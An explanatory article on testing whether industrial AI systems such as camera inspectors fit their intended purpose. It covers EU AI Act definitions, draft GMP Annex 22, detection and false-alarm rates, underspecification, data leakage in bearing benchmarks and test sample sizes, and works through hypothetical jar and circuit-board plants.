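# Verifying that an industrial AI system fits its intended purpose: robustness, interpretability and trust

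## What it means for an AI system to fit its purpose

Factories, power grids, hospitals and drilling companies use industrial AI systems to inspect products, forecast demand, predict breakdowns or steer equipment. At least one component of such a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A typical example is a camera system that inspects circuit boards. An industrial AI system fits its purpose if it does the job its buyer needs, keeps doing it when conditions in the plant change, and is clear enough to the people who work with it that they know when to follow it and when to overrule it.

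### Purpose, verification and validation

The EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page adds that this includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The provider specifies the purpose in the instructions for use and technical documentation, but also in sales materials and statements. If it promises good results on any production line in a brochure, it widens the purpose, regardless of what the engineers intended. The 2026 amendments to *Article 3* did not change this wording. The Act also defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, rather than as a test score.

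For an engineer, context and conditions mean the system's users, its inputs, and the range of equipment, sites and environments in which it is used. Engineers call that range the operating conditions, or the operational design domain.

Software testers have long distinguished verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that a system meeting those requirements does the job its users need done. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes validation as making sure that the system solves the right problem for the user. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, borrows a similar definition from the international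 standards body ISO, under which objective evidence must confirm that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

A hypothetical plant that seals jars of sauce buys a camera system under a written requirement to flag at least 90% of the faulty lids in an agreed set of photographs, each within a fifth of a second. The system does both, so it passes verification. But the plant bought it to keep leaking jars out of the shops, and most leaks come from a hairline crack under the rim, which a camera mounted above the belt cannot see. Leaking jars still reach customers, so the system fails validation because of a mistake in the requirement, not a bug. Adel and colleagues apply the same two checks to data, asking "is the data right?" for verification and "is it the right data?" for validation. The plant's photographs could all be labelled correctly and still be the wrong data,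 because they don't show the crack that causes most leaks.

Machine-learning engineers and the AI Act use "validation data" to mean data used to evaluate and tune a model during development. A supplier who reports high accuracy on validation data has therefore not yet validated the system in the sense the plant needs, which is to show that it fits its intended purpose there.

### The model and the system around it

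The model is only the learned component, which in the jar plant takes an image and outputs a number. The system also includes the lamp and camera that produce the image, the software that compares the number with a threshold, the arm that pushes a jar off the belt, the operator who looks at the rejected jars, and the procedure the operator follows. A good model can be part of a bad system. If the model flags 18 of 20 faulty jars and a hurried operator puts three of those back on the belt, the model has caught 90% of the faulty jars but the plant has caught only 75%. A second inspection further down the line could raise the plant's figure without any change to the model.

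DNV, an assurance company that certifies ships and energy installations, also takes this wider view. Irvine's *Towards trustworthy industrial AI systems* summarises a DNV position paper that lists what makes an industrial AI system trustworthy. The list includes a clearly defined purpose and an appropriate division of dependence between people and machines, neither of which is a property of a model.

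### Counting right and wrong decisions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) interviewed fifteen practitioners about eleven properties of AI systems for *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*. Correctness came out as the most important, followed by how closely the model matched the data it would process in use. The sample is small and includes some of the researchers' own contacts, though the ranking is unsurprising. Correctness covers both catching bad items and leaving good ones alone, and a single accuracy percentage can hide a failure at either.

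A table of decisions keeps them apart. Suppose the plant runs 1,000 jars past the camera, of which careful hand inspection shows 20 to be faulty (all figures invented):

| | System flags the jar | System passes the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Jar is faulty | 18 (detections) | 2 (misses) |
| Jar is good | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (correct passes) |

The detection rate is the share of defective items that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Statisticians call a flag a "positive", so the false positive rate in NIST's guidance is the false-alarm rate, and the false negative rate is 100% minus the detection rate.

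Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, comes to 949 / 1,000, or 94.9%. A system that never flags anything would get 980 jars right and score 98%. By plain accuracy the useless system wins, because faulty jars are rare. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the detection rate and the share of good items that the system passes:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)) / 2

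The camera system scores (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%, and the system that never flags anything scores 50%. This average also has a weakness, because it gives both kinds of error equal weight. A system with a 99% detection rate and a 14% false-alarm rate also scores 92.5%, but it would suit a maker of brake parts far better than the camera system would, and it might ruin a maker of cheap jars. The two rates therefore need to be reported separately, even alongside a summary score.

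The table also shows that of the 67 jars the system flags and sends to the operator, only 18 (about 27%) are faulty. Lowering the threshold would catch more faulty jars but also send the operator more good ones, so the choice of threshold depends on the system and its purpose as much as on the model.

### Robustness, interpretability and trust

All of this describes one batch of jars under one lamp. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds over a stated set of changes in conditions. NIST uses a looser definition from ISO, which requires only that a system maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A tester cannot test for this until someone specifies the circumstances. A jar-inspection system may perform just as well when the lamp dims by a fifth but fail completely when the plant changes the colour of its lids. A robustness claim also needs a performance measure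 and a limit on how far it may fall. NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. This is a reasonable aim for designers, but it cannot be a test requirement because nobody can list those uses in advance.

Researchers mostly measure robustness by tracking task scores such as accuracy. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) criticises this practice for lacking a theoretical justification. For a plant, the detection and false-alarm rates are still the natural figures to keep steady, because they measure how well the system does its job.

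Published definitions of interpretability differ on what a person is meant to understand. Wang and colleagues use the word for a quality that lets people understand how an algorithm works. NIST calls that explainability, and uses interpretability for the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. Adel and colleagues add that two clinicians can receive the same explanation of a diagnosis, and one may find it sound while the other finds it unacceptable. It therefore makes little sense to call a model interpretable without saying for whom and for what task. A data scientist looking for a fault in the training data may need to see which pixels mattered, while an operator with four seconds per jar needs to know where on the lid to look. Interpretability can be tested if it is defined as how well a stated group of people can understand a system's behaviour for a stated task.

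Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and reliance is what the person does with its outputs. People may trust a poor system because its screens are well designed, or stop using a good one because it made an embarrassing mistake in the first week. Trustworthiness also depends on the task. Irvine compares an AI system to an expert to whom people delegate decisions, and how closely they examine the expert's advice depends on the stakes. A camera may deserve trust for sorting jars but not for certifying that their contents are sterile.

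A plant should therefore aim for appropriate reliance rather than more trust. Operators rely on the system appropriately when they follow it where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. In the hypothetical batch, an operator who obeyed every flag would throw away 49 good jars, while one who had learnt to ignore flags would ship leaking ones.

What each of these words means depends on the job, so a general-purpose test cannot show whether a system fits its purpose. NIST seems to agree. Its draft evaluation framework, released for comment in the summer of 2026, gives organisations a method for building assessments around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

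### Why ordinary software checking falls short

Conventional software suits verification because somebody wrote its rules down. If a controller must close a valve above 80 degrees, a tester can read the relevant line of code, try 79, 80 and 81 degrees, and trace any failure to an instruction. Nobody can write such a rule for what a damaged lid looks like in every light, so engineers state the requirement partly through examples. They collect thousands of photographs labelled "good" or "faulty", and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Adel and colleagues point out that the data then need testing as well as the software, and that some models keep adapting to new data, so their responses can change after the test. Wang and colleagues note that testing the data is hard because real-world data commonly contain biases and many of their defects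 are difficult to detect.

The standard check on a learned model is to set aside some of the examples at random before training and score the model on them afterwards. A good score supports a claim about further examples from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on the held-out examples, and shows that the differences between such models can matter a lot. If the models behave differently in other conditions, the score can't be used to tell which are good, and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

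The simplest demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues uses a textbook model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. In the model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. For example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. They found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

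The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. Copies of a larger network trained on far more data varied less under pixelation (a standard deviation of 0.8 points) but more when the researchers reduced the contrast (1.9 points). These were the most severe distortions in the benchmark, and the effect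 depends on the type of change. When the researchers altered the brightness, the standard deviation among the ResNet-50 copies was only 0.3 points.

A medical experiment in the same paper more closely resembles a factory replacing a camera. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values of their last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on all four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

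Because of underspecification, some separately trained copies of a model work with a new camera and others do not, and the ordinary test cannot distinguish them. People often attribute failures in use to a different cause, a misleading clue in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Training on such pictures rewards any model for learning the ink, so one would expect every copy to share the defect.

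When a supplier retrains a model with the same method and data and reaches the same score, the buyer still receives a different model. Someone has to test the version that will run directly for the behaviour the plant needs. Results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring sound behaviour need not lower the ordinary score. Their cases come from photographs, medicine, genetics and language, not production lines. The mechanism does not depend on what the images show, but only tests on a plant's own equipment can show how much the behaviour of models with the same score varies there.

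### A proposed account of where failures begin

When many models fit the same examples, the cause may lie in how the examples were produced. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that industrial failures stem from what engineers measure and how they encode their goals, both of which come before the model. The paper calls measurement "digitalization", which covers everything that turns physical reality into data, including sensors, sampling rates and the choice of features. Goal encoding turns what people want into a quantity that a training program can optimise. Digitalization links the physical world to a "representational" world of data, and goal encoding links the world of human knowledge and intentions to the world of machines.

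In Xiao and colleagues' account, the data and the objective together determine which models count as acceptable solutions. They describe that set by asking whether a workable solution exists, whether several different ones fit equally well, whether they stay stable under disturbance, and whether people can understand and act on them. Having several equal fits is underspecification again, for which they cite D'Amour and colleagues. They add two causes. Data that omit relevant facts enlarge the set of models that fit, and an objective that omits relevant costs gives no ground for choosing well among them. The jar plant had both problems, because the camera could not see the crack and the pass mark did not cover leaks. Xiao and colleagues call this pattern hidden infeasibility, because a solution looks valid only until someone checks the missing fact.

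Xiao and colleagues' most convincing example is drilling. Several arrangements of rock can produce the same survey readings, and a model that optimises average accuracy gives a trivial misjudgement the same weight as one that sends a crew to drill a dry hole, which may cost millions of dollars. Their surgical example is weaker. They count seven reported incidents with TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons, before it gained a machine-learning component in 2021, and more than 100 malfunctions by 2025. But they do not say how many operations used it in either period, and a rise in reports does not by itself show that the new component caused the injuries. They also blame the Iberian blackout of April 2025 partly on AI tools that gave no early warning, which they attribute to slow sensing and objectives that put too little weight on stability. This is their own interpretation, and they offer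 no test of the tools.

Xiao and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and its cases as illustrative, and they acknowledge that it includes no method for detecting a mismatch. Its categories are broad enough that an analyst could fit almost any failure into them after the fact. The framework would be more credible if someone used it to predict correctly which systems would fail. One part needs no experiment because it is close to a truism: if two physical states produce the same data, no amount of training will let a model tell them apart from those data. The plant could have checked for this before buying anything by holding a leaking jar under the camera.

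## Stating the purpose, the operating conditions and the pass marks

The jar plant's written requirement left out the crack that caused most of its leaks. To avoid such a mistake, before anyone tests the system, the people who know the process have to write down which decision the system supports, under what conditions it will work and how well it must perform. Annex 22, a draft EU rule for medicine factories, describes in some detail what such a document should contain. Most of its clauses would work just as well in other kinds of factory.

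### Draft Annex 22 and its status

Medicine makers in the EU follow rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP), which include annexes on particular subjects. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex on AI with PIC/S, a scheme through which medicine inspectorates in many countries align their rules. The draft released for comment in July 2025, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that learned their function from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must stop learning before they go into use and always give the same output for the same input.

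The annex is not yet in force. In February, EMA (2026) reported that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, but by June its *Final Minutes* (2026) put publication in early 2027. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, still described the text as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. The wording may change, including the exclusion of generative models, which EMA was reconsidering at a workshop announced in its *Good manufacturing practice*.

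Under the draft's general principles, process experts, quality staff, data scientists and IT staff should work together from the choice of algorithm onwards. Even when a supplier has trained and tested the model, the manufacturer should hold and review the documentation, so it cannot leave the statement of purpose to the supplier.

### A circuit-board line

In a hypothetical example, a plant makes 10,000 circuit boards a day, 1% of them defective. Inspectors now check every board and find 95% of the defective ones, so five of the day's 100 defective boards reach customers. The plant wants to install a camera system that scores every board and flags those above a threshold. An inspector will decide on every flagged board, and the rest will go straight to packing.

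The system must flag at least 98% of defective boards and at most 3% of good ones. The plant wants the detection rate shown with 95% confidence in each of 12 subgroups. If a system's true detection rate in a subgroup is below 98%, it must therefore have at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that subgroup.

### Describing the intended use

Clause 3.1 of the draft requires a detailed description of the tasks that the model assists or automates. A "process subject matter expert" is responsible for the description, and the manufacturer approves it before acceptance testing starts. "Selects the finished boards that an inspector must examine before packing" is a better description than "Inspects circuit boards", because a tester can check whether the system sent each board to the right place. The second description would be too vague for a tester to say what counts as a failure.

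The description must also cover the input data with "all common and rare variations", which PIC/S calls the input sample space. Nobody can meet this requirement literally, because some rare variations will not have been seen yet. The nearest practical substitute is a set of measurable limits. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a weld-inspection system for which process experts set such limits. They specified the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be turned by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. An image of a part turned by 35 degrees therefore falls outside the operating conditions. But limits cover only the quantities that someone thought to measure, so a part made of a new alloy could meet all three and still look unlike anything in the training data.

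Clause 3.1 also calls for known limitations and possible erroneous or biased inputs. On the circuit-board line, these would include blurred images, dust on the lens and solder joints hidden under components. The plant has to test the hidden joints another way, because the camera cannot capture them.

### Dividing the conditions into subgroups

Under clause 3.2, the manufacturer divides the input sample space into subgroups where applicable. The draft's suggested criteria are the output (accept or reject), the site or equipment, features of the material or product, and the type and severity of defects. The board plant uses three board families, two production lines and two lighting states, which gives 12 subgroups (3 × 2 × 2).

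An average over all twelve subgroups could hide a serious failure. If the subgroups have equal numbers of defective boards, and the system detects 99.7% of them in eleven subgroups but only 80% in the twelfth, the overall detection rate is still just above 98%. The plant would miss one in five defective boards in the twelfth subgroup, which might be the third board family running on the second line under old lamps.

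The two lines may need to be treated separately even if they have the same machines. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), who work for the industrial equipment maker ABB, point out in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that engineers adapt each machine to its specific purpose, so data from machines of the same type cannot simply be analysed together. They give no measurements to support this general observation, but a plant can easily check it by reporting each line's results separately.

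Bhandari describes a case in which the missing subgroup was a whole site. A medicine maker used an AI tool to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When a deviation's description lacked familiar terms from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool rated the risk low or at most medium, although some of these deviations should have been rated high. The quality team approved every classification because each looked reasonable on its own. The pattern appeared only when someone compared several months of results by site. Bhandari gives no counts and does not name the client, but a statement of purpose that listed the sites would have shown the gap before the packaging site started using the tool.

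Each subgroup needs its own defective boards to test on, so more subgroups are not always better. If the board plant also divided its boards by five types of defect, it would have 60 subgroups instead of 12. A plant with one especially dangerous defect might do better to set a single separate pass mark for that defect across all lines.

### The operator's responsibility and foreseeable misuse

Clause 3.3 covers models that advise a human operator. If the manufacturer tests such a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the description must include that person's responsibility. The manufacturer must then monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Bhandari calls this a trade and considers the human side harder, since most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

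The board plant's inspector sees only flagged boards, so the inspector can correct a false alarm but not a miss. Human review therefore gives the plant no reason to test the detection rate less thoroughly. Review could justify less thorough testing if the inspector saw every board along with the system's score.

The draft has no clause on misuse, but a purpose is easier to test if it also lists the ways people are likely to depart from it. Tan and Hoffmann imagine an operator in a process plant who asks a generative support system how to run the process in an unsafe state that looks more profitable. On the board line, a shift leader might do something more ordinary, such as raising the threshold to clear a backlog of flagged boards, or running a fourth board family because the system accepts its images. The plant can lock the threshold and make the system reject unknown board codes, then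 test that both controls work.

Put together, the plant's statement might look like this (all entries invented):

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | Which finished boards an inspector must examine before packing |
| Inputs | One overhead image per board, from three board families on two lines |
| Common variations | Lamps at 80% to 100% of their brightness when new; boards turned by up to 3 degrees |
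| Rare variations | Components from a substitute supplier; repaired boards |
| Known limits | The camera cannot see joints under components, which an X-ray station checks |
| Subgroups | 3 families × 2 lines × 2 lighting states (lamps above or below 90% brightness) |
| Inspector's responsibility | Examines every flagged board and decides whether to pass or scrap it |
| Foreseeable misuse | Raising the threshold to clear a backlog; running a fourth board family |

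### Choosing what to measure

Clause 4.1 requires metrics that suit the case. For a model that accepts or rejects products, it suggests a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong decisions) and several figures calculated from it. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective. The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1.

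Suppose the system only just meets both of the board plant's marks. On an average day it flags 98 of the 100 defective boards and 297 of the 9,900 good ones. Its precision is 98 / 395, or about 25%, and its F1 score is only about 0.40. A plant that had put "F1 above 0.9" in the contract would have rejected this system, even though the inspector would examine 395 boards instead of 10,000 and the system misses two defective boards where people missed five.

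### Deriving the pass marks

Under clause 4.2, the process expert defines the acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer approves them before acceptance testing. The order matters because a team that already knows its system scored 96% is likely to argue that 96% is enough. The criteria may differ between subgroups.

Clause 4.3, "No decrease", requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. For the board plant, this means a detection rate of at least 95%. But the clause treats performance as one quantity, and a new system may easily catch more defects than people did while also raising more false alarms. The draft gives a general instruction to act according to risk but does not specify how to weigh missed defects against false alarms.

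The plant can weigh them by cost. Suppose that a defective board costs €400 if it reaches a customer, and a false alarm costs €2 of the inspector's time. Leaving aside the inspector's own mistakes,

daily cost of errors = misses × €400 + false alarms × €2

A miss costs as much as 200 false alarms. It therefore pays to lower the threshold as long as each additional defective board caught brings fewer than 200 additional false alarms. If early trials suggest three possible settings, the costs compare as follows (all figures invented):

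| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 99 | €2,198 |
| 98% | 3% | 2 | 297 | €1,394 |
| 99% | 8% | 1 | 792 | €1,984 |

Moving from the top row to the middle row is well worth it, since it adds 66 false alarms for each extra defective board caught. Moving on to the bottom row adds 495 for a single extra board, which is too many. If a missed defect cost €4,000, as it might for boards in medical equipment, the bottom row would be the cheapest.

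The plant can't set the pass marks from costs alone. The same sort of calculation could justify a system that missed more defects than people did, if it saved enough in wages, and clause 4.3 rules that out. The plant also has limits that it can't exceed at any price. Its main customer accepts an average of four defective boards a day, so the system and the inspector together must catch 96 out of 100. The plant assumes that an inspector who examines flagged boards closely will wrongly pass 2% of the defective ones, but it still has to test this. On that assumption, the system must flag at least 96% / 98% of defective boards, which the plant rounds up to 98%.

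The limit on false alarms depends on how many boards the inspector can examine in a day. If the inspector can examine 400 flagged boards and 98 of them are defective, there is time for 302 false alarms. That is 3.05% of the 9,900 good boards, which the plant rounds down to 3%. Keeping false alarms low also matters because, according to Tan and Hoffmann, plant operators and maintenance technicians will turn a system off the first time it produces a false output they can't explain. Even at 3%, about three in four flagged boards will be good, and the plant should tell its inspectors this before the first shift.

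The inspectors' work also affects how the plant applies "No decrease". If inspectors wrongly passed 4% of the flagged defective boards instead of 2%, the combined detection rate would be 98% × 96%, or about 94%. The plant would then detect a smaller share of defective boards than before, even though the camera system had met its pass mark.

### When an error can injure someone

Safety engineers start from a tolerable rate of dangerous failures when a function could kill or injure people. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, list the limits per function for the four safety integrity levels used in railways. At level 1, the rate must be below 10⁻⁵ an hour. At level 4, which covers signal interlocking on the Copenhagen metro, it must be below 10⁻⁸ an hour, or one dangerous failure in more than 11,000 years.

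Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that AI models, which typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, fall short of such limits. They are probably right, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy measures errors per decision and the safety limits measure dangerous failures per hour. Converting between them depends on how many decisions the system makes in an hour and how often an error leads to harm. The board plant's system may miss two defective boards a day, or about 0.08 an hour if the line runs round the clock. That would be more than 8,000 times the upper limit for level 1 if every missed board created a hazard, but comfortably within the limit if only one in a million did. The plant therefore needs to know which other safeguards, such as an electrical test or a fuse in the finished product, could prevent a dangerous defect from causing an accident.

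### What the rest of the draft builds on the statement

The remaining clauses depend heavily on this description. Under clause 5, the test data must represent the full input sample space and include every subgroup, with enough items in each for adequate statistical confidence. The manufacturer must justify excluding any data. Clause 6 keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. Unless the features are independent, it also requires training and testing to use different physical objects, so the plant can't train the model on one photograph of a board and test it on another photograph of the same board. Clause 7 requires an approved test plan containing the intended use, the metrics and the acceptance criteria. It also requires a documented investigation of any departure from the plan.

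Clause 8 requires a review of the features behind the model's decisions before anyone approves the test results. Under clause 9, the manufacturer sets a confidence threshold and considers letting the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Once the system is in operation, clause 10 requires the manufacturer to evaluate any change to the model, the process or the physical objects the model analyses, and to check regularly whether the inputs are still within the sample space. If the board plant changed its boards from green to blue, it would have to retest the system or justify not doing so. It would need a written sample space to tell whether blue boards counted as a change.

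### How the statement goes wrong

A plant can't apply "No decrease" without knowing how well its people perform today, and its records may overstate their performance. The board plant's inspectors find 95 defective boards a day and overlook five. If customers send back only one of those five, the plant will record 96 defective boards and calculate that its inspectors find 99% of them. It would then reject a system that detects 98%, although its inspectors find only 95%. If the plant instead guessed that its inspectors find 90%, it could accept a system that detects 92% and ship eight defective boards a day instead of five.

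One remedy is to mix boards with known defects into normal production without telling the inspectors. If they find 190 out of 200, the baseline detection rate is 95%. The planted defects have to resemble real ones, since obvious faults would make the inspectors look better than they are. The planted boards also have to cover the same lines, board families and lighting as the AI system's test.

Another common error is to measure something convenient in place of the real goal. The board plant has a year of photographs labelled with the inspectors' verdicts. If it treats those verdicts as the truth, the detection rate will measure agreement with the inspectors. A system that copied all their mistakes would score 100% while catching only 95% of the defective boards. A system that caught every defective board would also score 100%, but it would look slightly worse overall because the 5% that the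 inspectors had overlooked would count as false alarms. In Xiao and colleagues' account of industrial failures, this would be a fault in goal encoding, and no improvement to the model can fix it. As a remedy, clause 5.3 of the draft requires the manufacturer to verify the labels, for instance through several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests.

The operating conditions can go wrong in a similar way if someone derives them from whatever data are available. Engineers have to decide where the system must work before they can tell which data are right, yet Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose a workflow in which engineers define the operating conditions after acquiring "the right data". Suppose that all the board plant's photographs come from the first line, with new lamps. Operating conditions based on those photographs would cover three of the 12 subgroups, and the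 system could pass every test within those three. The plant would then use the system on both lines, as it intended when it bought it.

If the plant writes the conditions first, it can see the gap while there is still time to deal with it. It can collect photographs from the second line and under old lamps, or restrict the system to the first line and replace the lamps early. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that changing the operating conditions later is slow and expensive.

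## How much testing on representative data can show

The hypothetical board plant needs evidence that its camera system flags at least 98% of the defective boards in each of 12 subgroups. A test on representative boards can provide that evidence if the model has not been exposed to those boards in any form. The test also requires far more defective boards than most people would guess.

### Keeping the test data away from the model

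A test score is supposed to estimate how a system will do on new items. If information about the test items reaches the model during development, the score partly measures memory. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, and it usually happens by accident. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) list several ways it happens in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. Before setting the test data aside, an engineer may rescale all the data using their overall average, or may make altered copies of the examples, so that copies of one example end up in both the training and test sets. A team may also compare many models on the test set and keep the best, which makes the test set part of development.

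PIC/S's draft annex gives two ways to prevent this. The manufacturer can collect the test data after training has finished, or set them aside before training starts. In the second case, the developers must never have access to the test data, the system storing the data must log every access and change, and nobody may keep copies elsewhere. If a firm can't keep its staff separate, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only in a pair with a colleague who hasn't.

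The manufacturer must also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times. The count matters because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a supplier tests ten versions of a model, all slightly too weak, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### What leakage did to the bearing benchmarks

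The best-documented industrial case of leakage concerns bearings, which support rotating shafts. A damaged bearing vibrates differently from a healthy one, so engineers train models to recognise damage from vibration recordings. The most widely used public recordings come from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, where each damaged bearing was recorded under several motor loads. If recordings of one bearing go into both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the bearing, because each damaged bearing has only one fault.

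Vieira and colleagues measured the effect by testing the same trained neural network on different sets of recordings. Earlier comparisons had changed the training set too, so a lower score could have come from training on fewer bearings. Their score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen recording with a given fault above one without it, averaged over fault types. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. The ranges below cover three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network.

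| Source of the recordings | Bearings new to the model | Bearings seen in training, in another condition | Later parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 63–64% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 54–77% | 87–92% | 98.6–100% |
| Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | 99.9–100% |

In the middle column, "another condition" means a different load or speed for the first two sources and more severe damage for Ottawa. The Ottawa gap is small there, probably because researchers recorded each of those bearings both healthy and damaged, so identifying the bearing is less help in predicting whether it is damaged.

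The Case Western networks were trained on only three recordings each, so 63% is not an upper limit. In a separate experiment with 12 damaged bearings for training, Vieira and colleagues reached 85% on unseen bearings with a random forest (a vote among many simple decision trees) that used features chosen by engineers. The neural network reached 75%. Leakage can hide or reverse such differences. In a simulation with a theoretical maximum accuracy of 90.3%, one model scored above that maximum on a leaky test, but a simpler model was more accurate on new bearings once the training data included at least four bearings.

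The same problem affects published accuracy figures. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) reports that Hendriks and colleagues' networks correctly classified 95% of the Case Western recordings when the team split the data by load, but only 53% when it split the data by fault size, which puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. Even 53% may be too high, because recordings of the same healthy bearings were still in both sets. In another study, splitting the data by bearing lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simpler model, from 85.8% to 69.5%.

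Researchers have known about the problem for years, but Vieira and colleagues found no split by bearing in any of the 18 papers from 2025 they examined. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one gave no details. Nearly all reported scores above 97%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were picked at random. The original Paderborn paper provides some evidence on the other side, since it reported 98.3% accuracy with what looks like a strict split by bearing, although Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

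### Choosing what to hold out

How to split the data into training and test sets depends on what the test is meant to show. A maintenance team replaces bearings, so its model has to work on bearings that were not in its training data, and the test set must contain only such bearings. Many plants record which sensor produced a signal but not which bearing was fitted at the time. In that case, Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out all the data from some of the sensors.

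In chip-making, the natural unit for splitting data is the production lot, because wafers from one lot tend to share defect patterns. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, divided about 173,000 labelled wafer maps into training, tuning and test sets so that no lot appeared in more than one set. They did not measure how much a random split would have raised their scores, though the bearing results suggest the increase could have been large.

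The board plant should hold out whole production lots for the same reason, and take them from a later period than the training boards. Otherwise the model could be trained on Tuesday's boards and tested on Monday's, which never happens in use. To claim that the system would also work on a third production line, the plant would have to keep every board from at least one line out of training. With only two lines, it can train on one and test on the other, then swap them, but two such comparisons are weak evidence for a claim about lines in general.

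### Which defective boards reach the test

The plant can most easily get defective boards from the bin where inspectors put them, but that bin lacks the 5% of defective boards that inspectors overlook, whose defects are probably the hardest to see. If the system detects 99% of the boards in the bin and 50% of the overlooked ones, its true detection rate is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 96.6%, but a test on boards from the bin would show 99%. The plant therefore has to check the boards that inspectors passed, for instance with an electrical test, and add the defective ones to the test set in their natural proportion.

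Labelling errors in the other direction hurt the supplier. If 1% of the test boards labelled defective are really good, a perfect system will correctly accept them, but each will count as a miss. If the test uses 149 boards labelled defective and permits no misses, a perfect system would pass only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁹).

Making defective boards on purpose provides more test examples, but the test then shows how well the model detects deliberate defects, which may differ slightly from those that arise in production. The Paderborn recordings include bearings that researchers damaged deliberately and others that wore out in accelerated life tests. Models trained on the deliberately damaged bearings did poorly on the naturally worn ones, so Vieira and colleagues used only the worn bearings.

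### How many defective boards the plant needs

The draft annex gives no sample sizes, but the binomial formula supplies them. If a system misses each defective board with probability p, the chance of exactly k misses among n defective boards is

P(k misses) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The plant wants a system with a true miss rate above 2% to have at most a 5% chance of passing. It is enough to check a miss rate of exactly 2%, since a worse system passes less often. If the rule permits no miss, k is 0 and the formula reduces to

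0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

The plant therefore needs 149 defective boards in each subgroup. If the rule permits one miss, the chances of no miss and of one miss together must stay within 5%:

0.98ⁿ + n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This has no neat solution, but trying values gives 5.03% for 235 boards and 4.94% for 236, so the plant needs 236.

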